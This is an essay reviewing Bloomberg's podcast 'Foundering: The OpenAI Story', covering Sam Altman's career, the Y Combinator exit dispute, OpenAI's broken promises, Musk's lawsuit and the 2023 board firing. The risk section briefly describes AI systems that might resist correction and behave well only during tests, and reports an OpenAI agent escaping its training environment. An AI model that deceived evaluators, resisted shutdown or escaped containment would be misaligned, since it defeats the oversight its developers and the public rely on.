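# Foundering: The OpenAI Story, Bloomberg's podcast on Sam Altman

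## The series and its account of Altman's rise

*Foundering: The OpenAI Story* is a five-part podcast about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Bloomberg Technology released it in June 2024 as the fifth season of *Foundering*, a serialized show that covers one Silicon Valley drama each season. The reporter Ellen Huet hosts this season and also hosted the first, about the office-sharing company WeWork.

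The blurb for Bloomberg's *The OpenAI Story (Trailer)* advertises feuds, betrayals and billionaires, and introduces Altman as a man who has faced allegations of deceit for years. In *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley*, Huet described the series less sensationally to the tech critic Ed Zitron (2024), as a character study meant to help listeners decide whether they should trust Altman. An interviewer at a Bloomberg conference had asked Altman a similar question in 2023. According to Lily Jamali (2024) in *The making of Sam Altman*, he replied, "You shouldn't," and added that if the technology keeps growing more powerful, nobody should trust one company with it, and certainly not one person.

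| Part | Released | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 June 2024 | 39 min | Altman's career and the people who backed it |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 35 min | OpenAI's early years and its change of structure |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 32 min | Staff departures, and the hopes and fears around AI |
| 4 | 20 June 2024 | 22 min | Altman's support for a universal basic income (regular cash for everyone, without conditions) and his estranged sister, Annie |
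| 5 | 27 June 2024 | 48 min | The firing of November 2023 and Altman's return |

Bloomberg subscribers could hear the whole 176-minute season early. Shawn Wen was executive producer, Molly Nugent was associate producer, and Blake Maples was audio engineer. Mark Milian, Anne VanderMey, Seth Fiegerman, Tom Giles and Molly Schuetz edited the stories, and Rachel Metz, another Bloomberg reporter, contributed reporting to part two. On the day of the launch, Bloomberg published a companion article by Huet, *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024).

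OpenAI began in 2015 as a small nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. Altman and Elon Musk recruited for it and talked to the press, while Greg Brockman, an engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher who came from Google, ran it day to day. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems a human mind can. Earlier systems could do only one narrow task, such as playing one board game or predicting one kind of price. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of this capped-profit company and could dismiss its chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later.

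Y Combinator, or YC, is a startup accelerator. It takes in very young companies in batches, invests a little money in each for a share of the business, coaches the founders for about three months and then presents them to investors. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, and Jessica Livingston, who is married to him, started it in 2005 with two partners. Airbnb, Dropbox, Stripe and Reddit went through it. Altman was a founder in its first batch and its president from 2014 to 2019.

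### One patron after another

In the first episode, *OpenAI Part 1* (2024), subtitled "The Most Silicon Valley Man Alive", Huet asks how Altman amassed so much power. Huet's answer is that he formed close bonds with more powerful people, who then lent him their influence and money.

The companion article opens with an early example from 2005, when Altman called Lowell Winer, the head of business development at the wireless brand Boost Mobile, to ask for a meeting. Winer didn't know him, but Altman said that a representative of Sprint, Boost's parent company, had referred him. That year, at 19, Altman had founded Loopt, a tiny, struggling startup that aimed to use the GPS in people's phones to connect them with friends nearby. Boost was eventually persuaded. The interviewer in Mixergy's *Sam Altman on Y Combinator, Loopt & Work Habits* remembers a Boost commercial in which people ask "Where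 you at?" and which ends with a Loopt map on a flip phone.

Loopt might never have reached Winer's office without Graham. Altman told Y Combinator (2018) that Loopt began as a project after class at Stanford and would not have become a startup on its own. He had already accepted a summer internship at Goldman Sachs when he applied to the first YC batch. In The Social Radars' *Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI* (2025), Altman recalled Graham telling him that writing software would not be enough and that he must learn to do deals. Altman was eager to please and did what the adults said. He thinks he learned a shocking share of what he knows about business that summer.

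Huet told Jamali that, according to people who knew Altman then, Graham picked him as a favourite at once. In essays that founders treated almost as scripture, Graham praised Altman's ambition and cunning and recalled thinking, within minutes of their meeting, that this was what Bill Gates must have been like at nineteen. The series also includes Graham's line that Altman is "extremely good at becoming powerful". A famous story that the teenage Altman told YC, "I'm a sophomore and I'm coming", is exaggerated. Livingston, who has seen the email, now admits that Altman only mentioned politely that he was a sophomore.

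Patronage brought Altman money as well as reputation. When the payments company Stripe was new, Graham had the chance to buy 4% of it for $30,000, valuing the company at $750,000. He split the offer with Altman, who got 2% for $15,000. Altman has called it one of his best investments, and Huet told Zitron that Altman's fortune, which Bloomberg puts above a billion dollars, comes from early stakes like this one and not from OpenAI. The Stripe investment is the clearest example in the argument because Graham made it possible by choosing to share the offer. The investor Peter Thiel then gave Altman millions of dollars to invest in other startups.

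In 2014 Graham wanted to retire and handed YC to Altman, who was 28 and had sold Loopt, which had not really worked. Graham considered no other candidate. In The Social Radars' *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026), he describes spending about a year talking Altman into the job. He reasoned that Altman gets whatever he wants in life, so YC could not fail if Altman needed it to succeed in order to succeed himself. Graham now sees a flaw in this reasoning, because he never told Altman to work only on YC. Altman started OpenAI while he was president of YC, with Musk pledging most of the money. After Musk left, Altman found a new backer in Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft.

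### Did Graham push Altman out of Y Combinator?

Altman's friendship with Graham is central to Huet's argument, and part two of the series, *OpenAI Part2* (Huet, 2024), describes its low point. By 2018 Altman was running OpenAI and YC at once. In the episode, some of the people running YC complain that he has spread himself too thin, pushed to expand too fast and put his own interests first. According to an unnamed source, Graham flew in from the UK to ask Altman in person to step down. The narration says Graham had lost confidence in him but wanted no public drama, so they kept the backstory quiet.

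A version of this account of Altman's exit from YC had been in the newspapers since November 2023. Benzinga's *Paul Graham Clears Air On Sam Altman's Departure From Y Combinator* reports that in May 2024, after a former OpenAI board member said YC had hushed up the reasons for the exit, Graham posted a statement saying that YC had not fired Altman. Graham wrote that when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, "we (specifically Jessica)" told Altman that YC should find someone else to run it if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time, and Altman agreed. Graham added that it would also have been fine if Altman had chosen YC and hired a chief executive for OpenAI. The episode came out days after the statement, and its account of the exit includes no reply from Graham.

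Graham and Livingston told the story again on The Social Radars in March 2026 and said it was a lie that Altman had been fired. By their account, they read the press release, decided they needed a "heart to heart" with him, and told him he could not do both jobs. They said that they only wanted him to choose and that he was pleasant about it. But they also expressed a good deal of hurt. People at YC had felt neglected while Altman, its president, was busy elsewhere, which is close to the complaint in Huet's episode that he was stretched too thin.

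A month later Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long profile of Altman in *The New Yorker* that took the other side. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He Is Alive* (2026), a post on John Gruber's weblog Daring Fireball, quotes it at length. According to the profile, several YC partners complained to Graham about Altman's behaviour in 2018, and Graham and Livingston had a frank talk with him. Graham afterwards told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. The written record is odd. In a May 2019 blog post, YC said that Altman was becoming chairman; someone later edited the post to say that he had left any formal position, and then removed that phrase altogether. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he learned only much later. Farrow and Marantz cite several YC founders and partners and documents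 from the time, and report that Graham told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

Graham answered within days. He insisted again that nobody had removed Altman over the partners' distrust, and gave a different origin for the remark about lying. After Altman resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had always said the partners were happy, so he was either out of touch or lying. Graham added that Altman's successor made the same mistake, since no president likes to admit that the staff are miserable.

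These accounts conflict less than the dispute over the word "fired" suggests. Everyone agrees that YC's founders told Altman he could not keep both jobs, and that he then gave up YC. Graham told *The New Yorker* that they had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply "moral pressure", but they still gave Altman an ultimatum, even if he accepted it gracefully. The accounts differ on whether Altman could have stayed at YC and, if not, whether distrust was the reason.

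Neither side is disinterested. The partners who describe the mistrust do so anonymously, and some had grievances. Graham is defending a protégé, his own judgement in choosing him, and perhaps an investment. Gruber (2026) asked whether YC's stake in OpenAI should affect how people read Graham's statements. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which a source put that stake at about 0.6%, which is worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber also noted that Graham repeatedly says YC did not remove Altman, but has not said in these exchanges that Altman is honest.

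Huet's episode is well supported in saying that YC's founders pressed Altman to choose and that people inside YC resented him. Its claim that Graham had lost confidence in Altman rested on one source. More people have supported that claim since 2024, but Graham flatly contradicts it. The account of Graham's flight from the UK has weaker support. His statements of 2024 and 2026 neither confirm nor deny a journey, and in the first he says that Livingston, not he, delivered the message. The flight may well have happened, but the episode needed to say that Graham disputed the story around it.

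### Alliances and ability

Huet doesn't think Altman got ahead by charm instead of talent, though part one could be heard that way. When Zitron suggested that a barely technical man with a failed company had somehow risen to the top, Huet called the description unfair. Altman is "incredibly smart", Huet said, and a trained engineer who could surely build things. His special skill is relationships and deals. Many people told Huet that they had phoned Altman with a problem and he had solved it in five minutes, because he knew exactly whom to call. Someone who knew him when he was younger said his superpower was working out who was in charge, or best placed to help, and charming them into helping.

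Patronage explains Altman's rise better than luck or favouritism, and most of the evidence fits. Results cannot explain his early steps. In 2005 he had only a demo. By 2014 he had run one company, and *Keach Hagey details Altman's trajectory from a Stanford dropout*, a summary of an interview with his biographer, counts it as a commercial failure. Graham still gave him the presidency of YC, the most influential job in the startup world. But patronage alone does not explain why Graham chose Altman. All eight companies in the first YC batch had access to Graham, and their founders included the founders of Reddit and Emmett Shear, who went on to co-found Twitch. Only Altman received half of Graham's Stripe allocation and, later, the presidency.

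Graham's own explanation is that Altman had a particular kind of ability. Altman was the one in YC's first batch who raised serious money, from Sequoia, one of the best-known venture capital firms, and YC was soon sending other founders to him for fundraising advice. He could also succeed without charming people. He told Livingston and Carolynn Levy that in 2008 he froze on stage while auditioning in front of Steve Jobs for a place in an Apple launch event, but Apple liked the app and put him in the show. These sources are friendly to Altman. Livingston helped choose him for YC and Levy used to be his lawyer, so their praise of him is partly praise of their own judgment.

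His record as YC's president is harder to judge. The Hagey summary credits him with leading successes like Airbnb and Stripe, but YC had already produced both by the time he took over. He did change the kind of company YC pursued. He began recruiting founders personally, especially in energy and biotechnology, and by his own account visited all four private nuclear fusion companies he could find in the United States. He thought Helion was by far the best, brought it into YC and later invested a great deal of his own money in it. He didn't need a patron for any of this, although Graham had given him the position that let him do it.

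The early fundraising for OpenAI counts against the strong version of Huet's thesis. Altman was trying to set up the lab in the spring of 2015, and Livingston photographed his calendar for 1 April. It listed meetings that day with Musk, Tim Cook of Apple, Larry Page of Google and the venture capitalist John Doerr. Altman told Livingston and Levy that he could get in to see anybody, but that it was still "shockingly hard to actually raise money". He blames the nonprofit structure, which offered investors no return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after OpenAI had built language models that impressed people and set up a company that outsiders could invest in.

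## OpenAI's founding promises and the dispute over safety

Episode two ends with the Microsoft investment, which Huet treats as the last in a series of broken promises. OpenAI had presented itself as an antidote to Google, a nonprofit that would share its research. Four years later it relied on money and computers from Microsoft, a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Huet concludes that OpenAI often went back on its word when that was convenient. Events since 2024 support much of this, though the episode gets some facts wrong and a few of its examples are weak.

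### The nonprofit and its billion dollars

Brockman owned a lot of Stripe stock and Sutskever had sold a company to Google, so neither needed OpenAI to make him rich. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor, tells Huet that the first employees would get no equity and felt they were doing it for humanity. They worked on a robot butler, a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, and bots that played the video game Dota 2. One former employee remembers doing random things to see what would happen.

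Altman has since given a more practical reason for the nonprofit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from early 2025, he said the founders expected to run a research lab that published papers. They had no product, no revenue and no plan for either, and he said that with hindsight he would have set OpenAI up differently. This fits Huet's picture of the early years, but it means the structure OpenAI advertised as a moral commitment was also based partly on a wrong guess about how much money the work would need.

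Huet overstates Musk's part when she says OpenAI started with a billion-dollar commitment from him, plus some money from others. In a November 2015 email quoted by Entrepreneur, Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment so that the lab would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. When OpenAI launched, it announced the billion as a joint commitment from several funders and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

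OpenAI received far less money than it was promised. According to OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), an NPR report, puts his contribution at $38 million. Together, the other donors gave at least twice as much as Musk, although Huet calls him the main source of money and says the others gave nothing close. That may be true of each donor individually. When Musk left, OpenAI lost a very large pledge but much less actual funding.

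### What "open" meant

At the start, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's technology would be usable by everyone and open source, meaning that anyone could read, change and share the code. Years later he described OpenAI's openness as "open technology made available to everyone". Huet fairly objects that Google Search is available to everyone too. In 2023, Altman asked an audience in Munich how many of them would like OpenAI to open-source GPT-6 the day it finished training. The response surprised him, and he told them it was not going to happen.

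Huet's best evidence is an email from Sutskever a few months after the founding. He argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

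Huet infers that OpenAI never meant to share its science freely and kept up the appearance because it helped with hiring. The part about hiring is hard to dispute, but the rest goes a little too far. The email gives the view of one founder, Sutskever, and he expected the lab to go on sharing for some time, which it did. A spokesperson told Huet that the company's mission had stayed the same "but our tactics have had to change". The email weakens that defence, because Sutskever foresaw the change when OpenAI had almost nothing worth hiding, and OpenAI did not tell the public.

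In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might misuse it. Pieter Abbeel, an early researcher who had left by then, tells Huet that the release came with great marketing, caution, or both. Altman told Stratechery that he regrets some of the language and can see why people took it for hype, but that those who made the decision meant well. GPT-2 is a weak example of a broken promise, because OpenAI published the whole model nine months later. GPT-3, from 2020, is a better example, because OpenAI sold access to it and never released the model.

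When explaining why the models improved, Huet wrongly credits the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, with letting AI learn from messy, unlabelled text. Before that, Huet says, people had to label every piece of data as spam or not spam, cancer or not cancer. Learning without labels comes from the training task. If a model has to predict the next word, the text itself supplies the right answer. The transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, while older designs read them in sequence, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

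Google's researchers trained the first transformers to translate, using sentences that people had already translated. A few months earlier, OpenAI had trained an older kind of network on millions of unlabelled Amazon reviews by making it predict the next character. The GPT models combined the transformer with training by predicting unlabelled text.

The mistake barely affects the story, because Huet also reports that Sutskever already believed in scale. An update he sent to Musk and others, which OpenAI later published, supports this. He wrote it on 12 June 2017, the day the transformer paper appeared, and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Such experiments cost more than donors were giving.

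### Musk's exit and the Microsoft deal

OpenAI's leaders seem to have agreed that it needed a lot of money, but they disagreed about who should control it. Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In a post that TipRanks quotes, OpenAI said that in late 2017 it and Musk decided to create a for-profit company, and that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Musk withheld funding during the talks, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations. OpenAI also says Musk tried to make it part of Tesla. He left in 2018.

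Huet properly attributes this account to OpenAI, which published it after Musk sued. In his court filing, as quoted by OpenAI, Musk accepts that the founders discussed a for-profit arm in 2017 but says he insisted that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission. Ashlee Vance, a journalist and Musk biographer, says in the episode that employees wanted to go one way and Musk another, and that Altman emerged as the person to lead them. Huet presents this as a contest that Altman won, although she also says he had been only loosely involved in the lab until then.

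Altman tried to raise money for the nonprofit and failed. OpenAI then needed, as he put it, "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". As a compromise, it created a capped-profit company in 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year and supplied the computing power.

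Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft at the time, tells Huet that it is naive to equate corporations with corruption, since companies serve customers, employ people and exist within societies. Huet remarks that this is on brand for a billionaire venture capitalist, but the joke does not answer his argument. A better reply is that OpenAI had told donors and recruits it would be free of the need to make money for investors, a promise that would matter even if every corporation were benign. Huet grants that the deal may have been the most practical way to pursue the mission.

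### The promises since 2024

OpenAI has since dropped the cap on investors' returns too. In May 2025 it abandoned a plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. That October it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, which has since shrunk to 22.5%. Microsoft received 27% and now holds 23.3%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

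The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, at least formally, but the cap on profit is gone. Removing the cap supports Huet's thesis more strongly than anything in the episode, because the cap was the safeguard OpenAI offered in 2019 when it stopped being purely a nonprofit.

OpenAI has since moved slightly back toward its founding promise of openness. When asked in the Stratechery interview about the free models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Altman agreed that OpenAI should make models freely available. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, though it did not publish their training data. It keeps its most capable models closed. Competition, rather than the founding promise, appears to have prompted the release.

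Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case and filed again in federal court in August. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, alleging that Altman and Brockman had taken donations for a charitable purpose, then abandoned it and profited. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting him. OpenAI countersued, and its lawyers argued at trial that Musk had backed a for-profit arm, that he had donated without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his company xAI.

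After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years from the alleged breach to bring his main claim. According to Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that this period had begun much earlier, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, on his account, the profit caps were removed.

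The Decoder (2026) notes that the jury answered only the questions about timing. Musk says he will appeal. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. It does suggest that OpenAI changed course openly enough for a former insider to notice, which was not true of the plan in Sutskever's email.

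### Anthropic and the believers

Most of the third episode, *OpenAI Part 3* (Huet, 2024), is about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that this risk was outside the scope of the trial.

Huet starts with the departure in 2021 of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and six colleagues, who founded a rival, Anthropic, to build AI more safely. In old podcast recordings, Amodei says that GPT-2 had "freaked" him out and that he wanted an organization where safety principles ran from top to bottom. Anthropic's founders still went on building the kind of system that had frightened them. Huet takes Amodei's remarks as a veiled criticism of OpenAI and says the exit suggested that the group did not trust Altman to do the right thing. That is a reasonable guess, but Amodei does not say it in the recordings,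 and no founder of Anthropic gives Huet an interview in the episode. Listeners learn that senior people disagreed with OpenAI seriously enough to leave, but very little about what Altman had done.

Qiaochu Yuan came to fear AI doom through Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the subject. He became convinced that superintelligent AI would arrive before he retired, so he decided not to open a retirement account. He dropped out of a mathematics PhD after five years and drifted away from old friends who he thought did not understand what was happening. He compares the idea to a "black hole" because the closer he got to it, the less anything else mattered. He took jobs at AI safety organizations, and at parties and events he and other believers would talk to people for hours until they were frightened too. He now thinks part of the appeal was a boyish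 wish to become a hero by being clever.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, thinks the focus on imagined catastrophes is harmful because it takes time and money away from harms AI is causing now, including exploited workers, stolen data, discriminatory decisions and face recognition that fails more often on women with darker skin. She also considers talk of doom a form of advertising, because a system that might destroy the world must be very powerful. Yet she believes many of the doomers are sincere.

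The harms Bender lists are real, but the episode gives no evidence for her further claim that fear of extinction draws attention or money away from them. Huet mentions that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, each pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety. Nothing in the episode indicates that they would otherwise have spent that money on fixing biased algorithms.

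In 2019 OpenAI hired Patrick House, a neuroscientist and author, on a contract lasting a few months, and he wrote a novella of linked science fiction stories. House suggests that an apocalypse myth is a proven way to motivate people, especially in secular San Francisco. He does not know whether OpenAI ever used the book.

### Whether the fear is justified

By the end of the episode, Huet suggests that the AI industry tells disaster stories because they grip people, motivate employees and attract investors. Huet borrows an argument from Altman, who said in 2015 that people fear nuclear power more than coal, although coal is far deadlier, because a meltdown is dramatic and lung cancer is slow. Huet compares AI doom to a meltdown, and misinformation and racial bias to coal.

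The comparison assumes the point in dispute. People can count the deaths from coal and nuclear power because both have been in use for decades, but there is no safety record for machines more capable than humans.

A motive for believing something does not make it false, either. Hospitals raise money by talking about cancer, and many surgeons enjoy being heroes, but cancer is still dangerous. Bender's point about advertising shows that companies could profit from the belief that AI is dangerous, though promises of abundance attract investors too. Yuan's sacrifices show that he held that belief sincerely, but neither his sincerity nor the companies' potential profit bears on whether the belief is true.

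Nobody interviewed for the episode makes the technical case for the risk, so listeners hear why people might want to believe in it but hardly anything about why they think it is true. The case is roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well on some measure, so they do not write its goals directly. The system may have learned the goals they intended, or other goals that earned the same score, and developers cannot yet reliably tell which by inspecting it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction and to behave well during tests. If it were also much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, people might not be able to stop it.

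None of this requires the system to be malicious. In a recording that Huet plays in episode two, Sutskever compares such a system to people building a highway, who may love animals but do not ask them for permission.

Every step of this argument can be disputed. Training may produce goals that are good enough, developers may catch failures while systems are still weak, and intelligence may bring less power over the physical world than the argument requires. But part of the argument is no longer hypothetical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment used for its training. The escape was far from a takeover and does not show that the agent wanted power, but it was a failure of control at the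 company the series is about, and Bender's phrase "fantasy scenarios" does not describe it.

How much this matters depends partly on how capable AI is, and the series' account of that has dated badly. In June 2024 Huet told listeners that "we are still nowhere close to AGI" and that OpenAI's best models only mimicked people, while noting that some experts expected AGI within a few years. Mimicry is a poor description of what AI systems have done since. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and wrote out their proofs in ordinary language. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether such systems amount to AGI depends on the definition, and Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that the term had become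 almost completely devalued.

### Altman's changing position

In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a tech event that year he said AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He told *The New Yorker* that he had stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. By 2023 he was promising "abundance" and an end to poverty, and suggesting that people who wanted to stop AI were standing in the way. Huet thinks he became more moderate because it suited him, and reports that people privately complain he talks out of both sides of his mouth.

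The change was less clear-cut than that. In May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Huet mentions that tech leaders signed such statements but not that he was one of them. He was warning of extinction and promising abundance in the same months, which fits the complaint that he talks out of both sides of his mouth better than it fits a move to the middle. By early 2025 he sounded relaxed. He told Stratechery that he still favoured safety testing for the most advanced models and found it a little scary that governments seemed unlikely to require it, but "probably it'll be fine", since few people want to destroy the world. That addresses the risk from people who intend harm, but the case for existential risk is mainly about systems that nobody controls.

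On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that building smarter AI is imperative, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin, they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". They propose perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure, and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor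 what the models do.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is nearly right as the proposal stands, because a lab could endorse both principles today and change nothing about its next model. OpenAI does say that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a company that only wanted to sound powerful could have done so with less sacrifice. But shared limits would also hold back OpenAI's rivals. Given what became of the nonprofit, the open-source pledge and the profit cap, a limit that OpenAI can help loosen is not worth much until somebody else can enforce it.

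## The firing, the return and the verdict on Altman

The last episode, *OpenAI Part 5* (Huet, 2024), covers the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him under pressure from his staff. Huet uses these events to judge whether people can believe what Altman says. As of June 2024, the directors had explained very little about why they fired him. Several have since testified in Musk's lawsuit. Their testimony supports most of Huet's account but also reveals motives and mistakes that the episode does not cover.

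### Five days in November

In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a tech entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

In October Toner co-wrote a paper that briefly compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's more cautious approach. Huet calls the remarks pretty benign, but they upset Altman. Bloomberg reported that he went from director to director seeking votes to remove Toner, and sometimes claimed support he did not have. A source told Huet that Altman quoted one director as saying Toner obviously had to go, when that director was on her side. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that this account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection, and did not answer Huet's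 questions about the episode.

Toner told the TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. She said they were already talking seriously about firing him when he did this, because after years of similar behavior they could not believe what he told them.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined the video call from Las Vegas and found four directors waiting. Sutskever told him he was fired. The four had left out Brockman, Altman's closest ally, because they already had a majority. Minutes later they called Brockman to say he had lost his board seat too. They then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft had learned of the decision only a few minutes before Altman did.

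The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned. By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday Altman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, while Sutskever called a staff meeting that hardly anyone attended. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

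At about 1.30 on Monday morning, a group of employees drafted a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. By mid-afternoon, more than 95% of the nearly 800 staff had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Huet also points to the employees' financial interest. OpenAI, then valued at $86 billion, had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares, and certain investors said they might pull out if Altman stayed away. Anyone who hesitated could also see that nearly every colleague had signed. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but much weaker evidence about whether they thought him honest, since the board had given them almost nothing to judge by.

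Sutskever also signed it, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. On Tuesday night the two sides reached a deal. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, at first, their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The board would recruit new members, and OpenAI agreed to hire a law firm to investigate.

### Who was to blame

At Davos in January 2024, Brad Stone of Bloomberg suggested to Altman that he had deftly orchestrated his own return. Altman disagreed, saying that the firing had confused him but that he had accepted the board's right to do it. He said he had thought about coming back only when some directors phoned him the next morning. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive on the same panel, said employees had wanted him back and that talk of other forces was inaccurate.

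Altman was right that the board legally held all the power, but in practice it could keep him out only by losing the company's staff. How far he encouraged the staff revolt is disputed. McCauley testified that directors had heard he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She was repeating what others had told her, so the claim still needs to be confirmed.

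Reid Hoffman, who had left the board early in 2023, tells Huet that its members were to blame. He says three of the four had never really served on other boards, and that competent directors do not exclude a colleague because he might disagree. Huet points out that a few had sat on other boards. Hoffman then clarifies that he meant the boards of fast-growing tech companies.

Sutskever now partly agrees with Hoffman. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had some reason for secrecy before the vote, because they feared Altman would outmanoeuvre them, as he soon did. But that fear doesn't explain why they had no convincing account ready for staff after they fired him.

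OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale for the investigation and published only a summary, in March 2024. Rachel Metz says in the episode that the investigation essentially cleared Altman of wrongdoing, which is a little generous to him. OpenAI's announcement attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It said that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A director could accept this and still think that Altman had misled the board. Toner and McCauley responded that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. Because OpenAI has kept the findings private, outsiders cannot check which accusations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them.

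### Sutskever's reasons and Murati's screenshots

The biggest gap in the episode is why Sutskever turned on Altman. Huet suggests it may have been his beliefs about AI safety, and Shirin Ghaffary, another Bloomberg reporter, says his full motivation is still unknown.

Sutskever's deposition fills much of the gap. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He had considered it for at least a year, but waited until several directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority on the board. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

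These are mostly complaints about honesty and management. One concerned the research programme. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #12*, the journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct it. Sutskever testified that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Safety also mattered to Sutskever. In Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he tells the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Nothing in this testimony supports the internet theory that he had seen a terrifying new AI.

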